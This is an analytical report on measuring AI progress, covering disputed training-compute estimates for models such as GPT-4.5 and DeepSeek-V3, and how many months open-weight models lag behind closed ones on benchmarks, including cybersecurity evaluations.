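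Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of about 60. The study puts it at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁶, about a tenth of that, and an earlier Epoch AI list had 6.4 × 10²⁵. The lower figures are more consistent with the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even 100,000 chips running for 165 days at half their peak 16-bit speed would perform only about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes 10²⁷ as the "staggering" amount that GPT-5 would have needed to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, and OpenAI did not train GPT-5 at that scale.

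GPT-4.5 gained 2.5 log-odds over Llama 2. If Epoch AI's current estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute replaces the study's and β stays the same, the contribution of compute to this gain falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and the model effect shrinks from −1.3 to −0.5. Much of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency may therefore come from an overestimate of its compute.

Mertens and colleagues anticipated this objection, repeated the analysis without the 16 models, and still found that compute was the main source of gains at the frontier. But removing the large closed models also removes most of the evidence on how closed and open developers differ. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, whose compute figure is also problematic.

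The study puts DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, 19 times Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴, probably because the study counts all of the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database, counts only these active parameters. Multiplying all 671 billion by DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens and by six gives 6 × 10²⁵, which matches the study's figure.

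This weakens the robustness check. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 73.2 per cent, a rise of 1.8 in log-odds. (The paper's table prints 2.5, which is the total for GPT-4.5.) Mertens and colleagues attribute 1.5 of that rise to compute. With Epoch AI's figure and the same β, compute contributes only about 0.5, and better methods would have to account for most of the rest. This estimate is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change β, but the paper's error is large enough to affect the conclusion. The error also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, and the overestimate for GPT-4.5 does the same to OpenAI, so the 4.6-fold ratio between the two companies could be too high or too low.

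Some estimates of closed models' training compute can't be used in this kind of analysis because they are derived from benchmark scores. Where a company has published too little, as with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Epoch AI has sometimes fitted a curve to models with known compute and used it to estimate how much compute a model with a given score would need. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But if a closed developer had secret methods that made its compute four times as effective, this procedure would overestimate its compute fourfold and hide the advantage. Epoch AI therefore tells researchers to exclude such estimates when they study how benchmarks relate to compute.

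### Compute that the formula leaves out

The formula covers only pre-training, so it misses the compute used in post-training even when the parameter and token counts are exact. Until recently, this omission was small. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training.

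That changed with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning used to train them lets a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, though it calls this figure rough. Epoch believes this is how OpenAI made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks with less training compute.

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they do much of their computing while answering and the data do not record how much. When the team put them back, the Shapley shares stayed the same and frontier progress depended somewhat less on compute, which was still the largest factor. The exclusion makes sense for studying scaling but is a serious limitation for studying secrets, because it removes a technique worth roughly a factor of ten that OpenAI used before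 it was publicly known. The sample also ends in March 2025, and nearly all the leading models since then are reasoning models.

Models trained with equal compute can also differ in how much compute they use at inference. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark that counts the tokens models generate as well as their correct answers, found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 82.5 per cent using 83,600 tokens, while GPT-5.4, on a medium setting, scored 82.0 per cent using 3,200. The scores are nearly equal, but the open model generated 26 times as many tokens. OpenAI may know how to train models to reason more concisely, and a residual based on accuracy would not reflect that.

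Some compute goes into a model indirectly. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's compute total should include the compute for a larger model that wrote its training data. Mertens and colleagues find that the compute needed to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among the major developers, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left to imitate the original. The study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP for Minitron 4B is about the amount of compute used for the retraining. Adding the compute used to train the original model would eliminate the reduction.

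The total also omits compute used for research, which Epoch AI finds is far greater than the compute used for final training runs. A company that runs more experiments will find better settings, so part of its residual comes from using more compute.

### One benchmark, and one number per developer

A residual on one benchmark measures efficiency only on that benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, their broad conclusion held, and compute still accounted for about three-quarters of frontier performance. But the multiplier for shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the spread between a developer's models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Some developers had probably aimed their training at mathematics.

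Benchmark targeting also biases comparisons between open and closed models. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for public ones. If so, residuals from public benchmarks make open developers look more efficient than they are.

The regression also gives each developer one multiplier for all model sizes and the whole period, but the table's most striking multipliers vary widely with size. Microsoft is 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek in the full sample. The ratio is about 20 using the coefficients for the major developers' smaller models, and only 1.3 using those for their larger models. Microsoft is known for small models trained partly on text written by larger ones, and whatever made them efficient seems to have helped much less at scale. The 60-fold figure is therefore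 weak evidence of what Microsoft could do with a frontier-sized budget.

The slope β also varies with model size. It is 1.096 among the smaller models and 0.467 among the larger ones. Because the conversion formula divides by β, the difference of 0.523 between OpenAI and DeepSeek would be a multiplier of 3 with the first slope and 13 with the second.

To check their results, Mertens and colleagues replaced the three long periods with quarterly periods and monthly trends, tried two other shapes of curve, and added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the list of major developers. The results barely changed. They also let the slope differ by period. The estimates rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the errors were wide and the change was not statistically significant. These checks are good evidence that the variance shares don't depend on how the team modelled time or the curve. They don't test whether a multiplier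 estimated on small models applies to large ones.

Other studies make the same assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses the Llama models to estimate that compute efficiency improves about fivefold a year, with a range of twofold to tenfold. It excludes distilled models because their scores depend partly on another model's training. But it assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale, and notes that there is too little data to test this.

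### Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5

The difficulties all arise together when the residual favours the open model. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 with open weights in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gives it an ECI of 148.2. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute and scored less than two points higher.

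| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | 90% range for compute | ECI (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | Jan 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²³ to 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) |
| GPT-5 | Closed | Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Open | Jul 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²³ to 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) |
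| gpt-oss-120b | Open | Aug 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 140.8 (135.3–148.0) |

Comparing models from a single family gives a rough estimate of how much scores on this scale rise with compute. Llama 3.1 405B used about 32 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 8B and scored 13.5 points higher, or about 9 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, GPT-5's extra compute should have put it 9.5 points ahead of Kimi K2.5. It was only 1.8 points ahead, so Kimi K2.5 has a residual of nearly 8 points over GPT-5, equivalent to a compute multiplier of about 7.

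Taken literally, this would mean that Moonshot AI knows far more about training than OpenAI. There are several other explanations.

Kimi K2.5's later release explains only part of its advantage over GPT-5. It came out nearly six months after GPT-5, and at 3.5-fold a year, shared progress in methods would account for a factor of about 1.8, which leaves a multiplier of 4. An open model released around the same time as GPT-5 gives a similar result. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking came out two weeks before GPT-5, used about a fourteenth of the compute and scored 4.2 points lower. The Llama rate predicts a gap of 10 points, so the residual still favours the open model, by a multiplier of nearly 5.

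An error in the estimate of GPT-5's training compute could explain the whole residual. Epoch AI labels the estimate, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, "speculative", which in its guide means the true value could be up to 31 times higher or lower. If OpenAI used 10²⁵ FLOP, the residual would disappear. If it used 2 × 10²⁴, the bottom of the range, GPT-5 would have needed less compute than Kimi K2.5, and the residual would favour OpenAI.

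The open model may also have had help that isn't included in the figures, such as longer reasoning when it answers, heavier optimisation for public benchmarks, or training on the outputs of stronger models. OpenAI also had reasons to spend compute on things that do not raise a model's ECI score. Some of the residual may be real, because the company with the best model is not necessarily the most efficient.

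OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same week as GPT-5, and Epoch AI is confident in its estimate of gpt-oss-120b's training compute. Qwen3-235B Thinking used almost exactly the same amount of compute and scored five points higher. This suggests that Alibaba was at least as efficient as OpenAI, but the comparison is inconclusive because the score intervals overlap and OpenAI had little reason to put its best secrets into a model that anyone could download.

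The result also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2, with an ECI of 153.7, by the time Kimi K2.5 came out. GPT-5.2 would be the natural comparison, but Epoch AI has no compute estimate for it, or for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. Residuals are therefore hardest to calculate for the newest closed models, where any current secrets would be.

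### The best attainable score at each level of compute

Mertens and colleagues compare developers with a group average, but the knowledge gap is defined against a different baseline, the best model that public methods can produce. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate something close to that baseline in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*.

They used about 5,000 existing test results and tested another 2,400 or so open-weight models themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98 per cent of models at every level of pre-training compute. To place it that high, they counted each point of underestimation 49 times as heavily as each point of overestimation. They chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because a few outliers would determine a curve fitted to the maximum.

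At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 54 per cent on MATH Level 5. The equation from Mertens and colleagues predicts that a typical small developer in the last period would score about 19 per cent on MMLU-Pro with the same compute, after adjusting for guessing. If the boundary needs that adjustment too, it falls to about 51 per cent. The same formula converts the gap between the typical small developer and the boundary into a multiplier of more than 80. OpenAI's multiplier of 10 over small developers is therefore no evidence that it does better than the best public practice.

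Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the boundary moves over time. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the boundary on one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of new models under the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On MATH Level 5, newer models kept scoring above it. From the earliest to the latest models in the data, the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Level 5, and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

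Changes in method have affected what a given amount of compute can achieve much more in mathematics than in tests of broad knowledge. A regression based on MMLU-Pro, like the earlier one, is therefore likely to find a large role for compute and a small one for technique. Zhang and colleagues also found that, among newer models, the mathematics boundary rose mainly at the high-compute end. This is evidence against a multiplier that applies equally at every scale, and suggests comparisons between small models could understate what the leading developers know.

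The boundary depends on the top few per cent of models, which are also the most likely to have trained on test questions or close copies of them. Zhang and colleagues looked for this contamination in 90 models by checking whether those released after a 2025 mathematics competition did better on its problems than their scores on an older test predicted. They found a small increase that was not statistically significant, and they don't rule out modest contamination. The compute axis also covers only pre-training of the base model, so two models with very different amounts of reinforcement learning can appear at the same point on it.

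To measure the knowledge gap this way, a researcher would fit the boundary to open models and measure how far closed models rise above it. Zhang and colleagues instead fitted a separate curve to frontier models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and showed that the same S-shape fits them. The comparison would also require open models trained at the scale of closed ones, and there are few. Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, according to Epoch AI, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, used about a quarter of that. Estimating the open-model boundary at GPT-4.5's 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP therefore requires extending the curve to ten times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

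## How long open developers take to match closed models

Replication lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open model reaching it. Researchers need only test scores and public release dates to calculate it, so they can include the newest closed models. Capability residuals mostly can't cover those models, because nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic knows how much compute went into them.

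### Months behind and points behind

If the best scores to date for closed and open models are plotted over time, each forms a line that rises in steps, usually with the closed line on top. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the gap in points.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the gap on 3 December 2026 in both points and time. The scores come from a composite index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which is 31 points lower. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. That lag doesn't mean that an open model will reach 368 in another three months.

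An open developer's lag in months can change even if its gap in points doesn't, because the frontier's pace changes. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, a gain of about 1.1 points a month. *The Epoch Brief* reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), so the pace had doubled to about 2.2 points a month. Closed developers took seven months to gain eight points at the earlier pace and less than four at the later one, so an open developer that stayed eight points behind would seem to have halved its lag.

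The size of the gap in index points depends on which closed model is used for comparison. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open-weight models scored 54 on the company's main index, six points behind OpenAI's best model but three behind Google's and Anthropic's. If the gap is measured in time instead, the result depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag is smallest on launch day because it grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives.

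### Starting and stopping the clock

Many estimates use thresholds. The researcher picks a series of threshold scores on a benchmark, such as every fifth percentage point, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. For several thresholds, these models were OpenAI's o1-preview and, 4.3 months later, DeepSeek-R1. The researcher then averages the times across thresholds and benchmarks.

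Each matching time can be assigned to one of two dates. A backward-looking analysis assigns it to the open model's release date and measures the age of the closed models that open ones have just matched. A forward-looking analysis assigns it to the closed model's release date and measures how long open developers take to match that model. Policymakers usually want the forward-looking measure, but open developers have yet to match many recent closed models, so those times are still unknown.

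Suppose a closed model crosses 50 per cent on three benchmarks on 1 July. An open model matches it on one of them after two months, but by 1 December no open model has matched it on the other two. The lag on each of those two is already at least five months, so the average across all three must be at least four. An analyst who leaves out the two unmatched benchmarks will report a lag of only two months. If open models eventually catch up on them after eight and eleven months, the average will be seven months.

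Leaving out closed-model results that no open model has matched yet always makes the lag look shorter. The error is largest for the most recent closed models, so a constant lag will appear to shrink towards the present. Backward-looking analysis avoids this because it counts only the gaps that each open release closed and treats earlier years in the same way. It can give odd results for a single model, though, because a model that passes several thresholds at once closes old gaps along with new ones. Kimi K2.5, for example, closed one gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, although the model as a whole was less than ten months behind.

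Backward-looking figures also leave out any advance that no open model has matched yet. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was level with Claude models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had recorded. The paper's lag figure doesn't show how long open developers will take to match those jumps.

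### The current estimates

Epoch AI has estimated the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) twice. It first averaged how long the best open models took to match the best closed models' scores between January 2023 and October 2025. In May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available on each day of the year and looked for the last date when the closed frontier was not significantly better. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch AI index that covers only cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a lag for a test in which models reason about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

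A broader comparison from 2026 applied the threshold method to 17 benchmarks, eight of them private (their questions are not publicly available). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on both public and private tasks.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leaders since 2023 | ECI | 3.5, reported as 3 |
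| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leaders, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Leaders | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Leaders | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Leaders | Furniture assembly | 7 |
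| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Composite index | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Composite index | 6 |

Epoch AI's two estimates of the lag, three months and later four, are weak evidence that open developers fell further behind. The first has a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the method changed between the two. The lag has also varied widely around the average. In mid-2024, Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, so the lag was briefly zero.

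The rule for deciding when a model has caught up matters more than the change from three months to four. In the May 2026 analysis, an open model counts as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-estimates of the two scores. Replacing this generous test with a requirement that the open model score higher would lengthen the lag from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely. Kimi K2.6 is at least five months behind under the strict rule, but the two may count as level under a rule that accepts near-ties, which would shorten the lag.

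Raschka's two figures differ because one is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall, and the other is for Amazon Ergo, the best from an American company. A headline figure for open developers as a group measures how far behind their leader is, so most of them are further behind than that.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Analysts disagree even about whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months is down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. The language-model researcher Nathan Lambert judged in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 had cut the lag from 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5. But the 17-benchmark comparison found that the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since.

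*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) shows that the lag on Artificial Analysis' main index fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months for recent releases. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found a similar fall on that index, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026, the day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. But when Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 separate Artificial Analysis measures, the average lag stayed just under five months.

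Much of the fall probably comes from the index, whose current version consists of tests that are hard for today's models. Artificial Analysis applies the same tests to old models, so those from 2023 and 2024 bunch together near the bottom, where a small difference in score can shift the matching date by months. The index matches DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, which puts it 9.8 months behind. On Epoch AI's October 2025 scale, DeepSeek-V3 scored 132.3, a level that closed models first passed in September 2024 with o1-mini and o1-preview, which puts it 3.5 months behind. The steepness of the later fall depends on which starting point is right. The research firm SemiAnalysis deals with this problem by dividing the history into eras and judging each by the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

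### Two models, several lags

Comparing estimates for the same model avoids differences in timing and in which developer was leading. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Basis for comparison | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | 2 months | 2 months or less (coding only) |
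| Artificial Analysis' main index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | About 7 or more | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, all domains | 8 | 6 |

For each model, the longest lag in the table is at least three times the shortest. The developers' own results give the shortest lags, as expected, since developers choose which benchmarks to report. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, but its choice of domains still matters. Its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro includes abstract reasoning, where the model did badly, while its later assessment of GLM-5.2 does not.

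CAISI combines the results using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The fit finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain all the results. CAISI expresses ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, about the same as GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of success on a typical task are therefore about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 came out the day before DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the eight-month lag and the 14-fold difference in odds are two measures of the same gap.

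### Public and private benchmarks

Contamination and optimisation for public tests could both explain why open models tend to do worse on private ones.

CAISI's results fit that pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, against 91 for Claude Opus 4.6. It was slightly ahead on three public mathematics tests. But it scored 44 per cent against 60 on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 46 against 63 on the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2.

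But most of these public tests are also too easy to separate strong models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, scored at least 90 per cent on all three mathematics tests, where GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On PortBench, by contrast, GPT-5.4 mini scored 41 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. DeepSeek V4 Pro could have matched the frontier models in mathematics without having seen any of the questions in advance, because nearly all the models answer nearly every question correctly.

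Comparing a public and a private test of similar skills is fairer. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by only five points, 74 to 79. In log-odds, which allow for the tests' different difficulty, that gap is 0.28, less than half the 0.65 gap on PortBench, the private test. This is decent evidence that public coding scores overstate DeepSeek's ability, although fixing a bug and translating a whole program are different tasks.

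DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, a public set of hacking challenges, scoring 32 per cent against 46. DeepSeek had not reported a result on it. Open models seem to struggle with long tasks that require them to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, whether or not the questions are secret. AISI found a similar pattern when it compared short hacking tasks with simulated attacks on a whole network.

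Open models don't always do worse on private tests. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' fully private test of office work, behind Claude Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. It averaged nearly an hour per task, but no one could have trained on the questions. The same month, Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American hacking study in which leading US models averaged 76.2. A single estimate of Kimi K3's lag would average together office work, where it nearly leads, and hacking, where it is far behind.

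The gap of about four months between the public and private results in the 17-benchmark comparison is therefore too large for contamination alone to explain. Part of it reflects what private benchmarks tend to test. The private results are still the better guide to what open developers can do, because no one has optimised directly for the private benchmarks' questions.

### Errors in the scores and the dates

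Evaluators run open-weight models on their own machines or through a hosting company, and a badly configured host lowers the scores. This affects private benchmarks most, because their owners often keep the questions secret by avoiding the developer's own service and using third-party hosts that promise not to store data. Poor hosting could therefore explain some of the extra lag on private benchmarks. It can't explain the eight-month lag that CAISI found, because CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published GPQA score. Small choices in setup still matter, however. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

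The threshold method is also sensitive to luck, because the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than others to have had a favourable run. If the closed frontier rises by one point a month, a closed model that gets two lucky points will cross the threshold two months early, which lengthens the measured lag. Benchmark owners usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed developers more chances at a lucky score and makes the lag look longer. Untested open models also make it look longer, since the measured lag ends only when a tested open model crosses the threshold. Epoch AI thought its October 2025 chart exaggerated the latest gap because it did not yet have enough results for gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.

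Some private tests are not fully hidden from closed developers. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the owners of ARC-AGI have to send their semi-private questions to companies' servers to test closed models. If either practice raised closed models' scores, the lag estimated from private tests is somewhat too long.

On the other hand, all these estimates count from when the public can use a closed model, which understates the lag because its developer had the capability earlier. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so counting from the announcement adds nearly four months to any lag behind o3. Open developers also hold models back, but the known delays are shorter. For example, Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a service in mid-July 2026 and promised the weights for the end of the month.

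The best open-weight models in late 2026 are about 3 months behind closed models on broad public indices. The lag is more like 6 to 8 months on tests that are harder to prepare for, especially long tasks and hacking. Private benchmarks give a higher estimate, 8 to 10 months, but hosting problems, leaks, and closed models reaching a score early by chance could each have inflated it.

### How far behind are open recipes?

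All the figures so far are for open-weight models, so they measure when a capability became available to download, which can be long before anyone publishes how to train a model that has it. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI may have matched closed models using training methods they haven't published, in which case the capability gap would have closed with little change in public knowledge.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) likewise separates Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM from fully open projects such as OLMo, SmolLM and Marin. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their training data. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight releases from February 2023 to August 2026 includes no model from the fully open projects.

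A fully open model is also an open-weight model, so the best fully open model can't have a shorter lag than the best open-weight one. The total lag for fully open models at a given score is the time from the first closed model to reach it to the first open-weight model, plus the time from that open-weight model to the first fully open one. Both parts must be measured at the same score. Fully open models are now reaching scores that open-weight models passed some time ago, so adding today's three-month lag between closed and open-weight models to the second part would give the wrong total.

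These estimates cover the leading open-weight models and don't give a separate lag for fully open ones, but Epoch AI's data allow a rough bound. The October 2025 table lists the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 13B, from the end of 2024, without an ECI score. Training it took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half as much as Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 118. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 126. At 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, OLMo 2 13B could have matched GPT-4 only if the Allen Institute had trained it about 18 times as efficiently as Meta trained Llama. That is unlikely, so OLMo 2 13B was probably at least 21 months behind the closed frontier.

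The largest K2-Horizon model, from 2026, took much more compute to train, about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148. If the K2 Team trained as efficiently as Moonshot AI, the same rate implies that K2-Horizon would score about 4 points lower, at 144. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had passed that level by April 2025, so K2-Horizon would be at least eight months behind if it came out at the start of 2026, and more than a year behind if it came out in the second half.

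A reasonable central estimate is that fully open models in 2026 lag closed models by about a year, roughly three or four times the lag of the best open-weight models on public indices. This estimate could easily be off by six months. If Moonshot AI has better data or methods than it has published, K2-Horizon would score below 144 and the lag would be longer.

The recipes may lag by less than the models do, because fully open developers have small budgets. A company with Moonshot AI's chips could take the published K2-Horizon recipe, train a larger model and get a higher score without learning anything new.

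## Dividing the lag between computing power and knowledge

An open developer may be four months behind because it has too few chips, because it doesn't know how the closed developer did something, or because training a model takes time. Replication lag includes all three delays. Researchers can try to separate them by timing each stage of catching up, or by calculating how far behind a shortage of compute alone would put a developer and comparing that with the measured lag.

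### The stages of catching up

To match a new closed model, an open developer has to learn that the capability is possible, find a method, obtain chips, train the model and release it.

The first stage usually ends the day the closed developer makes its announcement. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares the announcement's effect to that of the first four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something can be done, others put more effort into doing it.

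Working out another lab's method can take weeks or most of a year. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. A small team of academics needed seven months to get close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. They knew the outline of its architecture but not the details of its training. Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80 per cent on a standard accuracy measure, against 90 for AlphaFold 2.

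Ho allows about three months for a new training run. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Reinforcement learning on an existing base model can be much quicker. The K2 Team's entire post-training took less than two weeks.

Adding up the stages would overstate the lag, because many of them overlap. Suppose a developer needs one month to find a method, four to obtain chips, three to pre-train a model, one for reinforcement learning, and one for testing and release. These total ten months, but if the developer bought its chips and pre-trained its base model before the closed model came out, only the method, reinforcement learning, and testing and release remain, and the lag is three months. In general, the lag is the time taken by the longest chain of steps that must be done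 in order, counting only the work left when the closed model came out.

How long a stage takes can also depend on both compute and knowledge. A shortage of chips slows the search for a method because the developer can test fewer ideas at once, and better methods shorten the training run. Timing the stages can therefore show what delayed a particular model, but not how much of the lag is due to knowledge.

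### The accounting identity

The alternative is to treat the lag as a difference in effective compute, C × M, where C is training compute and M is efficiency. The closed developer has C₁ and M₁, and the open one has C₀ and M₀.

If the closed developer's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, then L years ago it was smaller by a factor of G^L. An open model that has just matched the closed model of L years ago has that smaller amount. Therefore:

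(C₁ × M₁) / (C₀ × M₀) = G^L

Dividing both sides by the compute ratio, R = C₁/C₀, leaves the part due to efficiency:

M₁/M₀ = G^L / R

A result above 1 means that the closed developer gets more out of each operation than the open developer, and a result below 1 means the reverse.

Suppose closed developers' compute grows fourfold a year and their efficiency threefold, so their effective compute grows twelvefold (G = 12). If open models lag by four months (L = 1/3) and use a tenth of the compute, the total gap in effective compute is 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. Dividing by the tenfold compute gap gives an efficiency gap of 0.23, which means open developers would have to be more than four times as efficient as closed ones.

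The same equation gives the lag that compute alone should cause. If developers were equally efficient, one with a tenth of the compute would be log 10 / log 12 = 0.93 years behind, or about 11 months. The best open-weight developers are only about four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The values of G in this example are out of date. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. Efficiency is much harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is a tenfold improvement a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Multiplying Ho's figures by the fivefold growth in compute gives a G of 50, with a range of 10 to 250. The table shows the efficiency ratio M₁/M₀ for a tenfold compute gap.

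| Yearly growth in closed effective compute (G) | 3-month lag | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 1.9 |
| 250 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

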